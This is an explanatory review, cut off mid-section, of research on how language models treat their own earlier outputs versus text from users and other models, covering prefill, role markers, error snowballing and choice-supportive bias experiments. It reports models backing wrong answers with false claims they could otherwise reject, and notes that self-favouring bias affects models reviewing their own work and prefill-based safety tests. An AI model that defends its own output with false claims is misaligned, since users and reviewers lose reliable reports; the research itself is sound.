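# How language models treat their own earlier outputs compared with other people's

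## How a language model meets its own earlier words

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, continues text. In a long conversation, a growing share of that text is the model's own earlier answers, code and records of steps it took. The rest comes from users, documents, software tools and other models. People tend to judge options they chose more favorably than options they rejected, and in *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) ask whether language models do something similar. The answer matters in practice. Coding assistants often review code they have just written, and Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that many safety tests insert text into the model's side of a conversation and rely on the model to continue from it.

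A model may stand by its earlier answer because the answer is its own, or because any earlier text, whoever wrote it, makes similar text more likely to follow. These two causes look alike from the outside, and telling them apart requires care about what "its own" means for a language model.

### Tokens, turns and markers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The network computes a probability for every possible next token based on the tokens so far. A small piece of software called the sampler draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the end, and the network runs again on the longer sequence. From the second round on, the input includes text that the same network has just produced.

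This loop does not require two speakers. The dialogue comes from formatting, which Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* describes. Software turns a list of messages into one long sequence of tokens and adds role markers, which show where each message begins and whose it is. The common roles are the user (the person), the assistant (the model) and the system (standing instructions, usually at the start). The markers determine which text counts as the user's turn or the assistant's. Different models use different markers, even when they descend from the same base model, and a model performs much worse with the wrong ones.

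To get a reply, the software typically ends the model's input with the marker that opens an assistant turn. Hugging Face warns that without this marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The same network can write either side of the conversation, and the marker indicates which side comes next.

When the user writes again, the model receives the whole transcript. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, explains in *Using the Messages API* that its service is stateless by default, so a developer has to send the full conversation with every request. In its guide to Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic writes that the model "doesn't remember anything between requests", and that the program therefore resends the instructions, every earlier message and every tool result each time.

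As a language model processes each token, it computes intermediate values that it uses again when processing later tokens. These values can carry over between requests, because a service can store them to avoid computing them twice. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the store lasts five minutes by default, and each use renews it. After it expires, the service processes the full text again. An older version of that documentation, *Prompt Caching (beta)*, states that developers will receive the same response with or without the cache. The cache adds no memory of authorship, since it holds the same kind of values for the user's words as for the model's, and processing the same tokens again would reproduce them.

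Only the words of a model's earlier output and their markers remain. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, say of a deployed model that "its context is its record of what it wrote". If a model can tell its own text from other text, it must rely on the marker, the style and content, and how well each token fits what the network would have predicted at that point.

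Some services check whether earlier text has been changed. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes a test of whether anything before a block of the model's reasoning has changed since the model produced that block. If something has, the service can reject the request or drop the block. The test runs outside the model and gives the network no extra input that marks a sentence as authentic.

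### Three senses of "own"

In an ordinary chat, the same weights (the numbers that training fixed in the network) produced the earlier reply during the current conversation, and the markers label it as the assistant's. Developers and experimenters can create conversations where only some of these three facts hold.

The simplest way to give a language model an earlier output is to write it oneself. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude. A prefill is text that someone else places in the assistant turn, as if the model had written it. Wang and colleagues place prefills inside the model's reasoning, at the start of its visible answer, and in a complete earlier turn. In one of their examples, a model that normally prefers indie games to blockbusters has to continue an argument for blockbusters that breaks off mid-sentence in its own turn.

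Anthropic uses "prefill" more narrowly, to mean only an assistant message that comes last in the request. Its API accepts such a message for Claude 4.5 and earlier models and returns an error for newer ones. Developers can still write complete earlier assistant turns for the newer models, which is also prefill in the wider sense.

A second way is to replay another model's transcript. Evaluators do this to see how one model continues what another began. It also happens in everyday use. Claude Code has a setting that uses one model, Opus, to plan a task and another, Sonnet, to carry it out. After the switch, Sonnet reads the entire history, in which Opus's plan appears as the assistant's words.

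Researchers can also move a model's own words so that they follow a different request. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, asked a model to describe haggis, then placed the opening words of its reply after a request to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. The words came from the same weights and appeared in the assistant turn, but the model had not produced them in answer to the new request.

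| Text | Same weights? | Produced in this conversation? | In the assistant turn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's ordinary reply, one turn later | yes | yes | yes |
| A developer's words as a prefill | no | no | yes |
| Opus's plan, with Sonnet as the reader | no | yes | yes |
| The haggis opening after the other request | yes | no | yes |
| The model's old reply, pasted into a user message elsewhere | yes | no | no |

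The ordinary reply is the only on-policy text in the table, meaning that the model produced it in the context where it now appears. The rest is off-policy. The boundary is not always sharp in experiments. For example, an experimenter may keep a model's finished text but discard the long reasoning that came before it, and Khullar and colleagues concede that such text is no longer exactly on-policy.

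### Surprise, perplexity and entropy

Much of the evidence depends on how well a text fits a model's predictions, so we need three measures. Suppose a model has reached the word `return` in a line of code and gives four possible next tokens these probabilities: `total` 1/2, `result` 1/4, `count` 1/8 and `None` 1/8.

The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, S = −log p, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Here `total` has 1 bit of surprise, `result` has 2 bits, and `count` and `None` have 3 bits each.

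Output entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability before the next token arrives. It is the average surprise, weighted by the model's own probabilities:

H = −Σ p log p = (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 3) + (1/8 × 3) = 1.75 bits.

A model that gave `total` a probability of 1 would have an entropy of zero. Low entropy means confidence, whether or not the confidence is justified. (Many papers use natural logarithms and count in nats. 1.75 bits is about 1.21 nats.)

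The perplexity of a text is 2 raised to the average surprise per token, measured in bits. If the text continues with `total`, which has a surprise of 1 bit, and then with a token that had a probability of 1/8, which has a surprise of 3 bits, the average is 2 bits and the perplexity is 2² = 4. On average, the two tokens were as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely options.

On a model's own generations (on-policy text), the expected surprise of the incoming token equals the entropy just before it. If the sampler draws from exactly the probabilities above, it will pick `total` half the time, `result` a quarter of the time, and so on, so its picks will average 1.75 bits of surprise, the same as the entropy. G. and Lindsey build on this equality. Another author has no reason to follow these probabilities, and one who always writes `None` at this point will produce 3 bits of surprise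 every time.

Surprise is therefore a clue to authorship, but it can mislead. If an author always writes `total`, the surprise is only 1 bit, which is less than the average for the model's own choices. Stock phrases and passages memorised from the training data can also be very unsurprising, even though the model did not write them.

### What an experimenter can vary

A single code patch can illustrate the design of most experiments in this area. Khullar and colleagues gave models a report of a software fault, had them write a patch (a small code change meant to fix it), and asked for a rating of the patch's correctness. Experimenters can vary four things about such a patch.

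One variable is who actually wrote the patch, which may be the model rating it, another model, or a person. Its effect is hard to isolate because two authors rarely write the same patch, so changing the author usually changes the text and its quality too. One way around this is to have models A and B each rate both A's patch and B's patch, so that the rater changes while the patches stay the same.

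Position is the easiest cue to change while the text stays fixed. In one format used by Khullar and colleagues, a code patch appears in an earlier assistant turn and the user asks the model to rate "the above patch". In their baseline, the user supplies the patch in a new conversation as "a proposed code patch". No one states who wrote the patch, but its position implies an author. The wording also differs slightly between the two formats. Li and colleagues, by contrast, change only the header, which is the role word and any formatting that comes with it. They place the same short, neutral description in an assistant, user or system message and keep the later question identical token by token. In 13 of the 25 models they compared, changing the header was enough to distinguish the assistant version in the network's internal values. The researchers supplied the texts, so the design isolates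 the effect of the header from that of actual authorship.

A label is a statement of who wrote a text, such as "you wrote this" or "another model wrote this". It can be true or false, and it doesn't depend on where the text appears in the conversation. For example, an experimenter can leave a patch in the user's message and tell the model that it wrote the patch, whether or not it did.

Experiments can also vary whether the model sees its earlier output. The experimenter can leave the patch in the transcript, or remove it and ask the model to repair the same fault again. A model that proposes the same repair without seeing its first attempt is consistent only because the same weights tend to give the same answer to the same question. Any claim that the earlier text influenced the later one needs this consistency as a baseline. Wang and colleagues built such a baseline into their test of preferences.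 They asked each question in seven different wordings, with no earlier answer in view, and kept only the questions on which the model chose the same option every time. They then inserted text that argued for one side.

### Two hypotheses and their predictions

Coherence pressure is the tendency of any earlier text to make matching later text more probable, whoever wrote it. On this hypothesis, a patch in the transcript makes a favourable verdict on that patch more likely because documents tend to be consistent. The effect may well depend on where the patch appears, since speakers in a dialogue usually agree with what they said before, and a model trained on human dialogue will continue that pattern. But someone else's patch, placed in the assistant turn, should gain as much as the model's own would there.

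A self-directed effect would be an additional effect that occurs when the text is the model's own, and there is some reason to expect one. In pretraining, the long first stage in which a network learns to predict text from a huge collection, the network never receives its own outputs as inputs, and no speaker has a special role. Later training typically adjusts only what the assistant writes. G. and Lindsey argue that this sets the assistant apart from every other character the network could continue, and that a model might then benefit from detecting when the preceding text is its own.

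The patch makes the difference measurable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A gives its own patch 5 out of 10 when the user supplies it and 7 when it stands in the assistant turn, a gain of 2 points. Model A then rates B's patch in the same two positions. Coherence pressure alone predicts a gain of about 2 points again. If B's patch gains only half a point, there is an extra to explain:

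extra = (gain of own patch) − (gain of other's patch) = 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 points.

Because each patch is compared with itself, a general difference in quality between the two patches largely cancels out, at least while neither rating is near the end of the scale. With B as the rater, B's patch should gain more instead. If A's patch gains more with both raters, the more likely explanation is something about that patch.

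Such a result is hard to interpret because "own" has more than one sense. If both patches gain 2 points, the marker has an effect and actual authorship adds nothing further. Someone could still call the effect self-directed, in the thin sense that the model favours whatever the transcript assigns to the assistant. Supporting that reading over coherence pressure would require evidence that the model treats the assistant's side differently from another speaker's side in an equivalent place.

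An extra 1.5 points for a model's own patch would not show that authorship caused the preference either. A model's own text is usually less surprising to it than other people's, and post-trained models also continue their own text with lower entropy. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier work that traced judge models' preference for their own answers to this familiarity, because the judges gave higher scores to text with lower perplexity and their own text had low perplexity. A model could therefore favour its own patch without representing authorship at all, just because the patch is predictable to it. A researcher could test this by checking whether someone else's patch with the same perplexity for the rater gains as much. If it does, familiarity is enough to explain the extra points. If it gains less, authorship becomes a more likely explanation but remains unproven, because perplexity is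 an average and two patches with the same perplexity can have their surprising tokens in different places.

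## How earlier text steers later text, whoever wrote it

To predict text well, a language model has to infer things about the writer from the earlier text. A document with one spelling mistake probably contains more, and a review that opens with praise probably ends with a high mark. This is one reason models tend to continue text consistently, whoever wrote it. Evidence that a model treats its own text differently has to show an effect beyond this general tendency.

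### Text as evidence about its author

Suppose a model reads a long worked solution. One author in five is careless and gets half of all steps wrong. The rest are careful and get one step in twenty wrong. The first step contains an error. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

P(careless | error) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.10 / 0.14 ≈ 0.71.

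Before the error, each step had a 0.14 chance of being wrong. For the next step, the chance is now 0.71 × 0.5 + 0.29 × 0.05, or about 0.37. A second error would raise the probability that the author is careless to 0.96. Correct steps lower that probability slowly, because even careless authors get half their steps right. After a single error, it takes four correct steps in a row to bring it back below 0.2.

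The formula uses error rates and an error, but not the identity of whoever made the error. The result is 0.71 whether the faulty step came from a user, another model or the model itself. When hidden facts such as the author's care shape a text, the best possible predictor of that text behaves as if it were doing this calculation. Training pushes a language model in that direction, although no one programs the calculation into it.

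### Outputs as interventions

This reasoning is correct for a reader but can fail for a system that is also writing. If the network produced the faulty step itself, the error came from the sampler drawing an outcome that had a probability of 0.14, not from a careless author. The draw gives no new evidence about any author, so the probability of "careless" should stay at 0.2 and the risk of another error at 0.14.

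*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a theoretical paper from DeepMind, develops this into a general argument. Its smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. If the expert opens box 1, an observer can safely conclude that the prize is there. The model then has to choose a box with no information about where the prize is, so it gives each box a probability of 1/2 and samples box 1. If it treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, it now assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1, although the correct probability is still 1/2. It would have made the same mistake about box 2 if it had sampled that one.

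Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. Their remedy is to treat the model's own outputs as interventions, a term from the study of causation for a value that someone sets from outside. Write θ for the hidden fact, a for the action and o for what the model observes afterwards. The two ways of updating are

conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

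The second formula drops the factor P(a | θ), which is how likely the action is in each possible state of the world. The model can still learn from the action's results, but not from the fact that it took the action.

A second example shows how a model that conditions on its own actions gets stuck. One of five slot machines pays out with probability 0.75, and the others with probability 0.25. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The imitating model starts with a probability of 0.2 that any given machine is the best. If it plays number 3 and wins nothing, its probability for number 3 correctly falls to 0.08 under intervention. Under conditioning it rises to 0.33, because the model treats its own choice of number 3 as an expert's recommendation, which outweighs the loss. The paper shows three sample runs of twenty rounds for each method.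 With conditioning, the model settled on a wrong machine in two runs and kept playing it. With intervention, it ended up playing mostly the best machine in all three. These runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic behind them applies generally.

The paper argues that a language model should make different predictions after a word the user typed than after the same word sampled from the model, but that a pure predictor treats the two the same. It opens with an invented exchange in which a fast-food chatbot guesses that the menu has cheeseburgers, is told it has tacos, and later goes back to cheeseburgers. The authors didn't test any language models, but they expect the problem to be small when the rest of the text makes the hidden fact clear, and large when the text is ambiguous and the model can't find out more.

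Conditioning on a model's own samples is correct if the only aim is to produce plausible documents, because it yields careless and careful documents in the same proportions as the training data. Conditioning on them becomes a problem when the hidden fact lies outside the text, like the contents of a box or a menu.

Fixing it through training is hard. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act while an expert who knows the hidden fact shows what they would have done, and training it to give the expert's action a high probability. Recorded text includes no such expert, and they call learning from recordings alone an open problem. In a dialogue, the network would also have to learn each token both as something it reads and as something it wrote. A chat model's role markers might help it tell the two apart, but they would mislead it whenever someone else wrote the assistant turn.

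The argument also matters here because a model that followed it would do the opposite of favouring itself. Its own earlier claim would change its beliefs about the world less than the same claim from a user would.

### Repetition, exposure bias and snowballing

Repetition is the simplest case of a model's text feeding back on itself. Language models that always pick the most probable next token can fall into loops, where each copy of a sentence makes another copy more likely. In ordinary use the looping text is the model's own, but a user who pasted the sentence in twice should set off the same loop, because two identical lines in a document make a third more likely whoever wrote them. The slot-machine runs are a small controlled version of this feedback. They varied how the model treated its own past actions and included no one else's, so they don't compare the model's own text with other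 people's.

Exposure bias is the mismatch between pretraining, where the network never continues its own text, and use, where it has to. A small error can give the network a context unlike anything in training, which makes further errors more likely. Robotics has a similar problem, and a method called DAgger addresses it by having an expert label the situations the learner's own actions lead to. Ortega and colleagues distinguish exposure bias from self-delusion because DAgger helps less as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, but even a perfect predictor would delude itself.

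The exposure-bias account holds that a model's own text causes trouble because it differs from the text the model was trained on, so equally unusual text from another model should do the same harm. Comparing how a model continues its own openings with how it continues human ones would not isolate the effect of authorship, because the wording and quality of the openings would also differ.

Errors can also build on each other within a single answer. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested this on ChatGPT and GPT-4 with three sets of 500 yes/no questions:

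- whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime (it always was);
- whether a given US state ever had a senator who attended a given college (it never had);
- whether a list of twelve flights connects two cities (it never did).

Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No", GPT-4 in 95.67% of cases and ChatGPT in 98.40%, before any reasoning could take place. They were often wrong, with an average accuracy of 39.87% for ChatGPT and only 16.6% for GPT-4. They then justified the wrong answer with a false claim. GPT-4 denied that 9677 is prime, for example, and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. (The product is 9685.)

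The researchers then asked the same model about each false claim in a new session, such as whether 13 is a factor of 9677. ChatGPT recognised 67.37% of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87.03%. So after committing to an answer, the models often made false claims that they had the knowledge to avoid. Asking the models to think step by step made them far more accurate, but in about 95% of the cases GPT-4 still got wrong, it made claims it could reject when asked separately. Sampling more randomly made little difference.

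Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training that favours continuations consistent with the context (coherence pressure). They compared claims the model made after a wrong answer with the same claims examined on their own. They did not put the wrong "No" in a user's message and ask the model to explain it, so their results can't show whether it mattered that the model had written the "No" itself. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) suggests that authorship plays no special role. It groups snowballing with cases where a user supplies a false premise, and explains both by words in the context strengthening certain associations, as when a mention of *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" more likely.

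More recently, the single-author company preprint *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) checked the factual claims in long answers from the Qwen3 family of open models. It compared the chance of an unsupported claim after another unsupported claim with the chance after a supported one. (In the example of the careless author, these chances are 0.37 and 0.10, a ratio of about 3.6.) The ratio rose from 1.08 in the smallest model to 1.71 in the one with 8 billion parameters, while the chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell from 0.74 to 0.29. The larger models therefore made fewer errors overall, but their errors clustered more.

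Errors could cluster just because some topics are harder than others. Chakrabarti guards against this by using only answers that contain both supported and unsupported claims, but neighbouring claims within an answer can still share an obscure subject. Chakrabarti also used a stronger model's predictions to intervene in the text between an unsupported claim and the next claim, damping the tokens on which the two models disagreed most unusually. This prevented 21–60% of the follow-up errors. The result is good evidence that the text between claims affects later errors, but weaker evidence that the first error caused the second, because the correction also brings in the stronger model's knowledge. All the text came from the model under test, so there was no comparison with text from other sources.

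### Getting lost in conversation

The same worry applies to whole conversations. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) took 600 complete instructions for tasks such as coding, database queries and arithmetic, and split each into pieces. In one arithmetic problem, the model must work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready, then adds the other facts one message at a time. The study ran 15 models ten times on each version, for more than 200,000 conversations in all.

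Scores fell by an average of 39% when the instruction arrived in pieces. Splitting the instruction lost little information, since the models kept about 95% of their original score when they received all the pieces as one list. The score at the 90th percentile fell by only 16%, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but whether they did depended heavily on how the conversation happened to go.

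Laban and Hayashi trace this to four habits, one of which is relying too much on earlier wrong answers. Models tend to propose a full solution before they have all the facts, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then build on those assumptions. The two reasoning models in the study did no better. Their replies were about a third longer and contained more assumptions, and Laban and Hayashi suggest that a model can then confuse what the user required with what it made up. If that's right, the models fail because they don't keep enough track of who wrote what.

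In one extra condition, the simulated user repeated all the facts in a single message at the end of the split conversation. On four of the tasks, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, compared with 90.9 when the same facts were given with no conversation before them. The final message contained everything needed for a good answer, so the earlier conversation lowered the score by about 14 points. But that conversation included both the user's fragments and the model's replies, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the problem to the exchange between the user and the model, and argue that the model fails to grasp what the user intends.

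### Deleting the assistant's past replies

Removing the replies tests their effect more directly. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, using 350 real conversations of 5 to 10 rounds from two public collections of chat logs. They tested three open models (Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. From the second round on, each model answered the user's latest message once with the full history and once with the replies removed. GPT-5 then compared the two answers for quality and for staying on topic. One of the researchers checked 80 of its verdicts and agreed with over 90% of them.

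The table shows how many of the four models did about as well with less history. The threshold is fairly generous, since small losses also count as doing about as well.

| What the model still saw of the earlier conversation | Comparable quality | Comparably on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the last exchange | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
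| User messages, with a placeholder for each reply | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Deleting every reply did some harm, though often not much, and short summaries were enough to remove most of it. The harm was often modest partly because many messages don't depend on what came before. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the later user messages as new, self-contained requests, and deletion made little difference for these. Another 30.5% were follow-ups with concrete feedback, which a model can sometimes answer from scratch, and 33.1% were follow-ups without concrete feedback. Deletion did the most harm in the follow-ups. If a user asks for citations and then writes that the second one isn't working, the model needs its earlier list to identify that citation.

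In other cases, deleting the model's earlier replies helped. One user asked for code using a method called UMAP and later wanted another method, t-SNE. The model carried over a UMAP setting from its earlier reply, which introduced a bug, but it wrote correct code when that reply was deleted. On 103 of the split arithmetic problems from the work on getting lost in conversation, removing the replies recovered part of the lost accuracy.

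The study tested a filter that decides turn by turn whether to delete the replies. With this filter, GPT-5.2's answers were at least as good as with the full history on 91.6% of turns and used 37.7% fewer tokens. The study doesn't give the overall share of turns that were unaffected when all the replies were deleted, but deleting them all would do worse than the filter, which kept replies wherever they seemed useful.

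Despite the paper's title, the replies in its main experiment came from logs of GPT-4 and other commercial systems, not from the tested models. When Huang and colleagues repeated the test with each model's own replies in the history, the result changed for two models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B had done better with the logged replies than without them, but did worse with their own replies than without them. This comes close to comparing a model's own text with text from other systems. The likelier explanation for the difference is that the logged replies were better, though on its face the result goes against self-favouring.

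They also looked for "context pollution", where something from an earlier reply wrongly carries over into a later one. A judge model detected it in 104 of 729 answers by GPT-5.2, or 14.3%. The researchers took the 96 answers with the three most common kinds and replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, either Wikipedia passages or random code. When GPT-5.2 answered again, the judge detected no pollution in any of them, so length alone is not the cause. This result is partly to be expected, because an error can't carry over from a reply that has been removed, and some of these answers would probably have been free of pollution on a second try anyway.

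In one of those reruns, GPT-5.2 apologised that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies" and called those replies garbage, though they were the researchers' filler. Huang and colleagues take the remark as a hint that the model may give past assistant text a privileged status. This single anecdote shows that the model took text as its own because of where it appeared, but not that it relied on the text more as a result.

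*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used replies that the tested models had written themselves. The researchers started from 2,973 completed split-instruction conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They kept the user's messages, replaced every reply before the last with "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the final answer again. The average score rose slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577, but the effect varied widely by task and model. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that call software functions and fell by 0.133 on coding. DeepSeek V3.2's overall score fell by 0.149.

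Among the 1,924 conversations with a simple pass or fail, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into passes (50.9%) and 195 of 1,329 passes into failures (14.7%). The net gain was 108 conversations, or under 6%, which is smaller than it looks from the two percentages. Some of the changes are also noise. When the team repeated a set of single-reply replacements that had produced large effects, only 71.7% had the same kind of effect in all three runs, even with the sampling randomness turned off. Length again made almost no difference. In a subset of 264 conversations, repeating "Acknowledged" until it matched the length of the original reply gave a gain of 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the single word.

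Li and colleagues took 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than with the full instruction, and replaced the replies one at a time to see which mattered. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. On average, 57.6% of the replacements in a conversation changed nothing, 31.5% helped and 10.8% hurt. How far back a reply was gave almost no help in predicting whether it mattered.

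### The missing comparison

Deleting a reply removes its content, its place in the assistant turn and its authorship together. The experiments therefore show that earlier replies can improve or worsen later answers, but not how much of that effect comes from the words and how much from the model having written them. Separating the two would require attributing the same reply, word for word, to another speaker, which none of these studies did.

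One test is to show a model the faulty step from the worked solution twice, once in its own earlier turn and once in a user's message. If the model treats text only as evidence about a writer, and both placements are equally informative about who writes next, the step should raise the risk of another error by the same amount. The step should have less effect in the model's own turn if the model treats its outputs as interventions, and more if it favours its own words. Some popular signs of self-consistency don't distinguish between these cases. A model that repeats an answer still in its context may just be copying it, and a model that doesn't correct its own error may not correct a user's either.

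## Sticking to an earlier answer that is still visible

To isolate the effect of authorship, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) left an earlier answer visible and changed only the statement of who wrote it. This was one control in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, a larger study of when language models change their answers. They wanted to explain why models can seem stubborn about an answer yet drop it as soon as someone objects.

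In psychology, choice-supportive bias is people's tendency to rate an option more highly because they chose it. Kumaran and colleagues apply the term to a model that keeps an answer more often, and with more confidence, when its context shows that it gave that answer.

### The shown-or-hidden experiment

The main experiment used Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities. One question was whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is (a) 16.8 or (b) 25.3. The model got about three quarters of such questions right.

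Gemma first answered in a fixed form, such as "My answer is b". The researchers measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave to "a" and "b" at that point. These were too extreme, so the researchers softened them by a constant factor, chosen to match confidence to the actual rate of correct answers as closely as possible.

A second prompt then replayed the exchange. In the "shown" version, the first answer appeared in the assistant turn, and the user's next message identified it as the model's original answer. In the "hidden" version, "xx" replaced the answer's letter, and the user said so. The user also passed on advice from a fictional language model whose stated accuracy was between 50% and 100%. This adviser agreed with the first answer, opposed it, or had its answer replaced by "xx". Gemma could then keep or change its answer. With two displays, three kinds of advice and six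 accuracy levels, each question appeared in 36 versions.

The researchers could record the language model's first answer and confidence, then hide both from it. This design would be hard to use on people, who can't forget an answer on request.

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. Under opposing advice, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. With no advice, it never changed a visible answer, but the averages imply that it changed a hidden one about 12% of the time, because of random sampling and small differences between the prompts. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by an average of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

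Three other models showed the same bias, though GPT-4o differed in an important way:

| Model | Fall in changes of mind when the answer was visible (points) | Changes under opposing advice, answer hidden | Changes under opposing advice, answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | 24.5 | 81.8% | 36.2% |

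Without advice, GPT-4o almost never changed a visible answer (0.7% of cases, against 35.2% when the answer was hidden). But when an adviser disagreed, seeing its own answer made GPT-4o barely more likely to keep that answer. A fifth model, from DeepSeek, could not follow the advice sensibly, and the researchers did not analyse it further. All of these models are now old, and o1-preview answered only 150 questions per version.

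### How far the advice should have moved it

Some changes of mind are reasonable. If a model is 80% confident in b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time answers a, Bayes' rule gives

P(b | advice a) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63.

An ideal observer's confidence would therefore fall by 0.17, and it would keep its answer. With the first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as much as the ideal observer's would under opposing advice. In the example, a fall that large would take Gemma's confidence from 0.80 to about 0.37, and it would switch answers. Agreeing advice changed its confidence by only 1.10 times the ideal amount.

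On a two-choice question, an ideal observer switches only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. When the adviser was 50%, 60% or 70% accurate, Gemma usually switched unless its confidence was above about 77%, 92% or 96%, respectively. Advice that is 50% accurate is no better than chance and should have no influence, yet Gemma usually gave way to it even when it was 70% sure of its own answer.

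The same comparison shows that seeing the answer caused a separate error. Without advice, Gemma's final confidence matched the ideal almost exactly when the answer was hidden, but was 0.21 too high when it was visible. With opposing advice, its confidence was 0.30 too low when the answer was hidden and 0.09 too high when it was visible. The two errors offset each other when a model sees both its answer and opposing advice, so its confidence can look fairly close to ideal even though it is making both.

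A visible answer shouldn't raise confidence here, because it came from the same weights that are now answering the question again and contains nothing new. (For o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, the earlier answer might carry some information about reasoning that is no longer in view.) Kumaran (2026) examines the related question of whether the confidence that models state in words is an estimate of correctness, and the paper's title states its conclusion: *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*.

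### Copying, context and the author's name

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the bias arose because Gemma just copied the letter it saw. They asked it to pick the even number out of two, a task it always got right. In one version, they replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one and presented that as its own. Gemma changed the planted answer in 74.5% of cases, but its real answer in only 8.8%.

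This rules out blind copying, since Gemma must have processed the question again to treat the two answers so differently. It doesn't rule out a weaker tendency to keep whatever answer is visible. Gemma kept an obviously wrong answer in about a quarter of cases, although some of the advice may have contributed to that. The task was also so easy that Gemma would usually answer correctly despite a moderate tendency of this kind.

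The bias might also arise because text in the prompt counts for more than knowledge stored in the weights. To test this, the researchers invented cities with four-letter names and listed 400 of them with their latitudes, so that the facts and the earlier answer were both in the prompt. Most of the bias remained. Answers changed in 17.2% of cases when the earlier answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden. According to the main text, this bias did not differ significantly in size from the original, but a figure caption describes it as significantly smaller.

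The last control is the one that matters most for the question of self-directed consistency. The second prompt now attributed the original answer to another language model of similar size and added that this model's accuracy was unknown. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and in 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference that was not statistically significant. Compared with the main experiment,

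extra = (32.5 − 13.1) − (31.3 − 33.2) = 19.4 + 1.9 = 21.3 points.

The whole effect depended on the label. The prompt that Kumaran and colleagues print differs from the original only in the user's second message, so the answer was apparently still in the assistant turn, and one sentence from the user was enough to override what that position implied about who wrote it. If coherence pressure were the whole explanation, the answer should have kept some of its influence under the new label.

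Gemma's confidence rose when its own answer was visible, but it was no more likely to keep an answer attributed to another model. Ortega and colleagues recommend the opposite, that a model should learn from another system's answer but not from its own.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency. There are other explanations, because the new prompt changed more than the name. It warned that the first model's accuracy was unknown, while the original prompt didn't mention Gemma's accuracy. It also invited Gemma to change another model's answer, which is closer to a request to edit than to reconsider. Stating that the other model's accuracy was 75%, about the same as Gemma's, would remove the first difference, but the paper reports this control only for Gemma 3 12B.

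*LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang, 2025) found that choice-supportive bias varied greatly with how the prompt was built and how much of the context it preserved. The bias was stronger when the agents perceived that they were in control.

Even if the label alone causes the effect, it could be self-directed only in the thin sense. A network that learned from human dialogue that speakers stand by their own answers would favour an answer labelled "yours", but not the same answer labelled as someone else's.

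### Arguments that the model is told it wrote

In Kumaran and colleagues' main experiment, the label "yours" supported the answer that the model had just given, but it can also be attached to an argument against that answer. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 2,052 multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects. The researchers first instructed each model to argue for a wrong option in one, three, five or ten sentences. In a new session, the same model answered the question normally. If it was right, the researchers showed it the argument for the wrong option and asked again.

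In the anonymous version, the prompt introduced the argument only as reasoning that supports another choice. The self-attributed version differed only in adding that the model had produced this reasoning in an earlier session, when asked the same question. Since the first answer was always correct, every switch was a mistake.

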